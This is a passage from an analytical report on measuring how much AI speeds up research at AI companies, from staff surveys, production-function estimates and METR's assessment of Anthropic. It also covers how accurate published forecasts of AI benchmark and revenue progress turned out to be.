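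Some of the survey's framing may also have encouraged low answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, a stricter tier of Anthropic's safety precautions, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would be one of the main inputs in deciding whether to rule that tier in or out. The crucial question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording had plausibly made staff understate what the model could do, but classed it as a minor issue. METR had no evidence of how much it had changed the answers.

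METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups had strongly pressured anyone, although it had seen only summaries of them. It agreed with the low-risk conclusion because of its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of science. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

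Anthropic may not have needed the adjusted count to reach its conclusion. It hadn't set a pass mark for the survey, but it expected a model that crossed the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all of the company's research areas. Five positive answers out of 16 could arguably fall short of that. Reporting the first answers, the follow-up answers and the missing one side by side would have made the case less tidy but let readers judge it for themselves.

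METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either adding an option such as "<1%" or letting respondents enter any percentage. Testing the questions beforehand would also help. AI Impacts asks trial respondents to talk aloud as they answer, to learn how they understand each question. A few such sessions at Anthropic, held before the answers counted towards a safety decision, might have revealed that people had different thresholds in mind.

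### What a test of stability would need

An AI company could measure all three causes of change with one panel of staff:

1. The company gives each member a code, so that it can link her answers over time without publishing her name.
2. In April it asks how much AI helped her in March. In May it asks about March again, among many other questions. Her true gain in March can't have changed, so the difference comes from random variation or fading memory.
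3. A coin toss decides which of two wordings each member gets in April, and another toss decides which she gets in May. Some members therefore see the same wording twice and others see both.
4. If anyone needs to clarify an answer, the company puts the same questions to everyone, or to a random sample. The interviewer doesn't know what people said the first time.
5. The company repeats the exercise a year later, asking about the latest month in the same words.

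The analyst estimates random error from the pairs of answers to the same wording. The steps are to take the base-2 logarithm of each multiplier, square the difference between each person's two answers, average the squares, halve that average and take the square root. The result is the typical error of one answer, in doublings. Comparing the average answers to the two wordings gives the effect of wording. A change over the year that is much larger than the random error of the averages suggests that people are responding to something other than chance, though it could be hype rather than better tools.

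Published surveys have partly tested whether the same experts give the same answer twice. Grace and colleagues randomise the wording but survey mostly different people each time. METR's respondents answered several wordings, but only on one occasion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel behind *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* at least one question again after several rounds.

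Keeping a panel together is difficult. When Zhang and colleagues contacted the 352 people from the 2016 survey three years later, 84 responded, and only 49 gave answers that could be matched and used. At that rate, a surveyor would need to start with about 700 people to get 100 usable pairs of answers. A company can reach its own staff more easily and doesn't have to wait three years, but it will lose track of people who leave. If those who benefit least from AI leave first, the average gain among the remaining members will rise even if nobody changes their answer.

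## Forecasts of AI progress checked against what happened

Since 2021, several groups have recorded forecasts of AI progress and later compared them with what happened. Most of their questions were about benchmark scores and other publicly reported numbers, and only a few were about how much AI would speed up research.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the distant future, and had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either group's views.

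By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
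| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought each of the four results was unlikely, but the same advances in language models lay behind all of them, so these forecasts are closer to one bad miss than to four. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and one in 500 based on the experts'. If the results had been perfectly linked, it would have equaled the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The true chance is somewhere between these two cases.

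The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or figures that change slowly, which suits such rules. Pooling forecasts usually improves accuracy, and here taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved it by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

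An earlier experiment by Steinhardt, which ran from 2021 to 2023, found the same weakness in forecasts of scores on the MATH benchmark. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that the actual score fell in the far tail of their predicted ranges. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The researchers' improvement suggests that they can learn from a miss when they see the result within a year.

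### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters in a later survey predicted benchmark results much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and posts. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, much sooner than most researchers did. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results.

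| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
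| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The announcement also made the overall FrontierMath forecast look better than it was, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The median forecast was well below the final score among people who answered before the announcement and somewhat above it among those who answered afterwards.

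Epoch AI judged the median forecasts nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. That was generous to the OSWorld forecast, because Epoch AI first used a result of 66.3% and the correct result was 72.6%. The scored tasks also changed on two of the benchmarks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, and the final RE-Bench score covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

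On Cybench, some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because high scores would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters predicted scores that were too high, partly because they expected companies to train their models hard for it.

About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 ranges did. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because the ranges were checked against only five scores, one for each benchmark. For revenue, only 58% of ranges contained the result.

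The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and Epoch AI later put the year-end total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. Multiplying the newer figure by 3.4 gives about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. The outdated starting figure therefore made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36, and underestimated growth added another factor of 1.4. Forecasts of research speedup can have the same problem, because an engineer who misjudges how much AI speeds up her work now may carry that error into her forecast for next year.

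Forecasters also gave OpenAI a 30% chance of raising its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. They correctly thought it more likely than not that the company would raise its ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy. These questions tested how well people could predict the company's decisions as well as its models.

Some of the best forecasters overestimated progress on benchmarks. Cotra came third, but she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, helped to run the survey, and three of its staff also finished in the top 41. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they did worst on questions where they had expected faster progress than occurred. People who expected machines to surpass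 humans by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, so one year of benchmark scores didn't help show which group was right.

### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra published new forecasts in January 2026 and has scored some of them early. One was about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The longest published time horizon was then just under five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

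In February METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who by then worked at METR, explained why she now considered her original forecast of 24 hours much too low, and guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by December. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the model was solving most of them. A single measurement this imprecise was weak evidence against her original forecast, though she had also seen AI agents write large programs such as a compiler.

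She had also listed ten things that AI might be able to do by the end of 2026. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about a 20% chance. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she assessed them as of 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Done | Not yet |
| Organising events | Unclear | Not yet |
| Making films | Not yet, but close | Not yet |
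| Designing games | Probably done | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Done | Arguably done |

The easier mathematics task was to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, where several AI systems got perfect scores. The harder task was to write a paper that a top journal or conference could accept. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but people told Cotra that the agents couldn't yet explain their results well enough to write such a paper. She still counted the prediction as beaten in spirit because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics.

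Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may still prove accurate, however. They implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and by mid-August it had completed three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. Its experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also take part. Only 20 of the industry members work at one of five leading AI companies, so the panel mostly reflects the views of well-informed people outside those companies.

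In its first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is comparable to credit cards, level 8 to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026 and, in its June report, compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had taken part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which brought it closer to the experts'. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than one. Nobody repeated the question after only a few weeks, so it is unclear how many of these larger changes were random.

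Some of LEAP's forecasts are already out of date. In the spring of 2026, members predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, starting from a published figure of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

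The panel was also too cautious about programming. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But that score came from only 15 problems, so the forecasts for 2026 and 2030 differed by about three correct answers.

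### A share of votes mistaken for a probability

LEAP panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress, 23%, is one of LEAP's most quoted results. The institute initially misdescribed it as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

An expert's probability of rapid progress is a different quantity from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The share she expects on average is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. If she gives the single most likely share instead, she answers 10%.

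*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* pointed out that nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from their answers. The institute then corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Correcting the description does not fix the data, because some experts probably misread the question too, and at least one panellist has said that he did.

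The unusual wording is justified because it makes it possible to score the forecasts eventually. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The institute's 2026 question about human-level AI uses the panel's votes more clearly. It asks for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree that such AI exists.

### Forecasts of acceleration itself

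Few forecasts are about the speed of AI progress rather than the level it will reach. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight experts who had done AI research or forecast AI progress. Its main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed.

They defined progress as growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The forecast event was a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as it had over the six years from 2018 through 2023.

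The event is more extreme than it may sound, because tripling the pace of progress means cubing the annual growth factor rather than tripling it. If effective compute grew tenfold each year from 2018 to 2024, a millionfold in total, the event would require another millionfold increase in only two years, or a thousandfold each year.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants were asked to suppose that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The experts may have barely moved because they already expected such systems or because they thought other obstacles would remain, but the medians don't show which. Both groups thought that superhuman scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would give them little new information, since many already expected such scores by 2027.

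METR calls the results only suggestive. Eighteen people took part, their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, and some of their explanations suggested they had understood the concepts differently. The definition also includes spending on chips, so the event could happen without any help from AI in research, although both groups thought a sharp speedup in computing power alone was unlikely.

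In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up research engineering at leading companies by around 2x by early 2027. By April 2026, in *My picture of the present in AI*, he put that speedup at about 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the speedup of overall AI progress at only 1.15x or 1.2x. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026.

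| Statement | What speeds up | AI's contribution only? | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot survey, August 2025 | Effective compute | No | Two years before 2029, compared with 2018–2024 | 8% or 20% chance of 3x |
| Greenblatt, late 2025 | Research engineering | Yes | Early 2027 | About 2x |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Research engineering | Yes | April 2026 | 1.6x |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Overall AI progress | Yes | April 2026 | 1.15x–1.2x |
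| Greenblatt, as Mowshowitz reports | AI progress | Probably | 2026 | 1.15x–1.3x |

None of these is directly comparable to METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate covers one company, includes every cause of the acceleration and uses a more recent baseline, so it can't settle the pilot's question, which nobody can score as a failure until 2029. It does suggest that Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was too low, since METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but it was uncertain enough that his figure could still be right. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration.

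Greenblatt has found AI progress both slower and faster than he expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, such as a time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate, but not that fast. He then expected progress in 2026 to be a little slower than in 2025. By the spring he had reversed that view and nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he wrote that one of his mistakes was expecting time horizons to be about four times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks, when the ratio now seemed to be about 20.

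### Whether experts overrate present help and underrate later progress

The developers in METR's early trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, while tournament participants underestimated how much AI would improve. These results don't establish a general rule that experts overrate AI's present help and underrate its later progress, so they don't justify lowering every self-report and raising every forecast.

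There are exceptions to both patterns. The programmers in the Copilot trial underestimated their productivity gain. The median AI Digest forecast was about right on two benchmarks and too high on a third. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest. Greenblatt thought this hadn't happened, although it depends on which code one counts.

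Another possible exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to a surge in AI capabilities. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimated that actual AI progress was about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. In November, however, Mowshowitz interpreted METR's new estimate to mean that the world was several months ahead of the scenario. Whether the scenario was too fast or too slow seems to depend on what is measured and when.

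The tournament's superforecasters predicted benchmark scores and METR's developers estimated their own speedup, but neither group did both. A company could test the rule by running a trial in which its staff estimate their current speedup and also forecast next year's result on the same tasks.

Someone who is sceptical of self-reports can still underestimate progress. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6x was far below the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shared his doubts about the 4x. They may well have been right to doubt the staff's figure, but Greenblatt's forecast for overall progress still seems to have been too low.

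### Exponential growth and old starting points

People often misjudge exponential growth, and LEAP's forecast of task length may be an example. Going from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of the year takes about 1.2 doublings in 255 days, or one every seven months. According to Greenblatt, that was roughly the long-run pace for METR's 50% time horizon, but in 2025 it had doubled about every 135 days. At the faster pace, 1.5 hours would grow to about 5.6 hours by the end of the year. The median expert seems to have predicted exponential growth, but at the old rate. (The comparison is rough, because LEAP asked about 80% reliability.)

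The starting figure was also out of date, as it had been for revenue. Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview when the survey opened, but METR hadn't yet published the model's score, so even a forecaster who knew the exact growth rate would have started from too low a figure.

Extending a steep trend can also produce a forecast that is too high. Scores on a benchmark with a fixed set of problems can't go above 100%, and the last problems may be unusually hard or faulty. Some AI Digest forecasters reasoned that SWE-bench Verified scores were in the steep part of their curve and would soon approach 90%, but they stopped at about 81%. A time horizon or a company's revenue has no such ceiling, so the same reasoning can produce forecasts that are too high for one measure and too low for another.

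### Which questions get asked, and when someone scores them

Forecasters prefer questions with clear answers, and AI tends to improve fastest on tasks with clear answers because companies can train models on them automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. Cotra says she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI. The finding that experts underestimate AI may therefore apply mainly to tasks with clear answers, and less to much of a researcher's work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

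Scoring forecasts early creates a further bias. If someone predicts a score for December, a result in May can show that the forecast was too low, but only the December result can show that it was too high. Suppose a panel makes ten such forecasts, five too low and five too high. By the middle of the year, AI may have overtaken three of the low ones. A reader who hears only about those three would conclude that the panel always underestimates AI. This bias could affect the LEAP forecasts that AI has overtaken and Cotra's early revision of her time-horizon forecast. It doesn't affect the AI Digest survey, because its organisers waited until the year had ended to score the forecasts. They found errors in both directions.

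Hindsight can also affect how people read a question. Cotra's mathematics prediction was about writing a publishable paper, but she scored it mostly on the theorems, which were the striking news by August. She acknowledged the ambiguity, but a scoring rule fixed in January would have left less to judgment. AI Digest used published resolution criteria, and Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving its questions, kept his own leaderboard entry anonymous.

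AI Digest and the AI Futures Project collected a new set of forecasts in January 2026. They added a question about uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up work, to the usual ones about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. The forecasts run to the end of December, after which the organisers can compare people's errors about uplift with their errors about benchmark scores. To score the uplift question, they will need a measured speedup rather than another staff survey.

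## From researchers' speed to the pace of AI progress

Even if we knew exactly how much faster researchers work, we would not know how much faster AI improves. Besides staff time, an AI company needs computing power to test ideas, time for the tests to run, and people who can tell which ideas are worth testing.

Suppose a researcher takes a day to write the code for an experiment, waits three days while it runs, and takes another day to interpret the result. If AI makes her ten times as fast at coding and interpretation, the cycle falls from 5 days to 3.2, so she gets results only about 1.6 times as fast. She could use the wait to work on other experiments, but only if her company has enough chips to run several at once.

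AI also changes which experiments people run. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. But more experiments needn't mean proportionally more discoveries. A reader who commented on Kwa's post about code output described testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before. Anthropic similarly wrote in April that AI was mostly speeding up its engineering, not its research judgment.

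Some progress doesn't depend on researchers' speed. Companies improve their models by training them on more chips, and faster researchers don't give a company more chips.

### Two formulas for labour and computing power

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of each input into an amount of output. Ryan Greenblatt used one in the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's 4x survey result:

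research progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Both inputs are multiples of what the company would have without AI's help. "Labour" means serial labour acceleration, which is how many times faster all staff would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. "Computing power" covers only the chips used for experiments. Research goes twice as fast if both inputs double, but only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast if labour alone doubles.

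This is a Cobb-Douglas function, the type used earlier for one person's tasks. Every doubling of labour adds the same 46%, so extra labour always helps, however scarce chips are.

A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") lets the analyst choose how well one input can stand in for the other. At an elasticity of 0.5 instead of Cobb-Douglas's 1, a value chosen purely for illustration, Greenblatt's formula becomes:

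research progress = 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/computing power)

If computing power does not increase, even infinitely fast staff could speed up research progress by at most 2.2x (1/0.45), because they would spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments.

Greenblatt thinks Cobb-Douglas is closer to the truth, at least for increases of less than about thirtyfold. It would have been hard to tell from early data which formula was closer, because with a labour acceleration of 1.55x, his guess for Anthropic in April, the two give 1.27x and 1.24x.

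### From 4x labour to 1.75x progress

Greenblatt converts labour acceleration into AI progress speedup in two steps:

1. If staff work four times as fast and computing power for experiments doesn't change, research on algorithms goes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast.
2. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which AI's help leaves unchanged. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.

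He is unsure of the exponent and finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. The table shows the AI progress speedup for each exponent and for the CES example.

| Labour acceleration | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 | CES, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.09x | 1.18x | 1.24x | 1.16x |
| 2x | 1.15x | 1.31x | 1.42x | 1.25x |
| 4x | 1.34x | 1.76x | 2.09x | 1.47x |
| Needed for 2x progress | 21x | 5.3x | 3.7x | Impossible |

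So even if the 4x were perfectly accurate, it could mean that the pace of AI progress had risen by a third or that it had more than doubled. Narrowing that range would take evidence on how much a company's research slows down when it has fewer chips or fewer people. A better survey would not narrow it.

Anthropic's own conversion is far more conservative. Under it, doubling the rate of progress requires a productivity gain of about 40x, ten times the observed gain. Greenblatt's formula gives that result only if the exponent is about 0.25, just below his range. Greenblatt is very sceptical of the 40x figure and understands that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model requires only about 8x.

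Anthropic may have meant that its survey would have to show 40x, because it regards the answers as loose impressions. But that would explain only part of the gap. If the true figure in April was 1.55x, staff overstated their gains by a factor of 2.6. With the same overstatement, a survey result of 40x would still mean a real acceleration of about 15x. Anthropic hasn't published its model, so outsiders can't tell whether it thinks labour matters less than Greenblatt does or trusts its survey less.

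### Working back from the amount of code

In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate labour acceleration without asking anyone how productive they felt. He started from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic had reported.

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work. Research output under a Cobb-Douglas function is code^0.5 × other work^0.5. Code has risen eightfold and other work hasn't changed, so a researcher's output has risen by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

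He then checks whether the answer depends on how well code can stand in for other work.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Time spent coding with AI | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The result barely depends on how well code substitutes for other work, because an eightfold rise in code implies about the same benefit to research either way. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it as it gets faster. They would write eight times as much only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would also free many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their day on it, so a much smaller speedup explains the extra code. This stability is partly luck, because it is greatest when code output has risen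 by a factor of about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8.

The assumption about how much of their time researchers spent coding before AI matters much more. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. The formula gives exactly 2x if the share was a third and 4.3x if it was 70%.

The new code may also be worth less per line than the old. Kwa considers several discounts:

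- AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than code where mistakes are costly. Allowing for this lowers the gain to between 2.3x and 2.7x.
- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers did tasks of both kinds, and their finished work contained about 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI, though the interval ran from 1.2 to 2.6. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code has risen only 4.4-fold, and the gain falls to between 1.8x and 2.1x.
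- Some code is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the links between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. Nobody would have written either by hand.
- Researchers may write more code than their work needs because writing it with AI is fun.

Kwa doubts that wordier AI code explains much of the recent increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa hasn't heard that newer models write much wordier code. He admits that people without time to read their code may let it get longer. Anthropic has said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

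His central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5x, between Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x and the survey's 4x. It would be higher if AI also helped with other work. A speedup of 1.3x on everything except code would raise the undiscounted figure from 2.8x to 3.2x.

Greenblatt's formula converts a 2.5x labour acceleration into a 1.66x speedup in research on algorithms and a 1.44x speedup in AI progress. Kwa calculates only the research speedup, and says a labour acceleration of about 3.5x would double the speed of research. Greenblatt's figure for doubling the pace of AI progress is 5.3x. The two figures are consistent because Kwa leaves out the one-third of AI progress that comes from larger training runs.

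An estimate of how much AI speeds up research is also a poor guide to how fast research will be in a few years, because computing power is growing too. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year. In Greenblatt's formula, that growth alone multiplies the effort going into research by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

Both methods predict the pace of AI progress from how fast the staff work. In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR instead measured how fast the company's models were improving and then asked why.

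METR had a small team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models and data on training, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models during the work.

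METR also disclosed several limits on its independence. Anthropic could decline requests and redact anything that wasn't public. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR added that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

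The redactions covered most of the key evidence, including the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts that an outsider would need to test Greenblatt's formula. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not have settled the matter.

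The main public evidence is Anthropic's combined benchmark index, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (AP (2026) shortened this to "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but METR's baseline covers 19 months.)

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. These gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and most fitted the data about equally well. Someone who preferred the lowest estimate could therefore conclude from the index alone that little had changed.

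The estimate also depends on which models are included. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that the higher of the two ratios in Anthropic's April chart, 1.86 and 4.28, relied on one jump of about 8 points in two months. Seven months and several models later, the estimate was close to the lower ratio. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could still be read as showing that Mythos Preview was a single leap, but the unreleased internal models couldn't, and including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

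When METR included other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later rise look steeper.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times. The judgment rests partly on the redacted evidence, so readers have to decide how far to trust the people who saw it.

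### How much of the doubling came from AI

A faster pace needn't mean that AI is helping with research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seemed to coincide with the first reasoning models in 2024, after people had found a better way to train models.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain Anthropic's doubling. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one interviewee said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

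If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The AI progress speedup is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7x, a little less than the headline figure. If AI caused half of the increase, the speedup is about 1.3x.

METR found that AI still provided most of this help by assisting people. It couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a low ceiling like the one in the CES example, where labour alone could never raise the pace of AI progress above 1.8x. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so this conclusion is among METR's hardest to check.

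### The polls that averaged 12x

In October, while METR was at Anthropic, staff there also used emoji reactions to vote in informal Slack polls on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. Brinsa reports that the average was about 12x and that METR treated it as very loose evidence.

The polls had most of the weaknesses of the earlier surveys and added the risk of anchoring. Colleagues can usually see each other's reactions on Slack, so an early cluster of high votes could have pulled later votes up. Another weakness was that the question was about speed, which can rise far more than the value of the work.

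To illustrate, if the true labour acceleration were 12x, Greenblatt's formula would give a speedup of 12^0.55, or 3.9x, for research on algorithms and about 2.9x for AI progress. The speedup in AI progress would be 1.7x with an exponent of 0.3 and 4.1x with an exponent of 0.7. METR's figures imply about 1.7x, so they fit the poll only if labour matters as little as Greenblatt thinks plausible, with an exponent of about 0.3.

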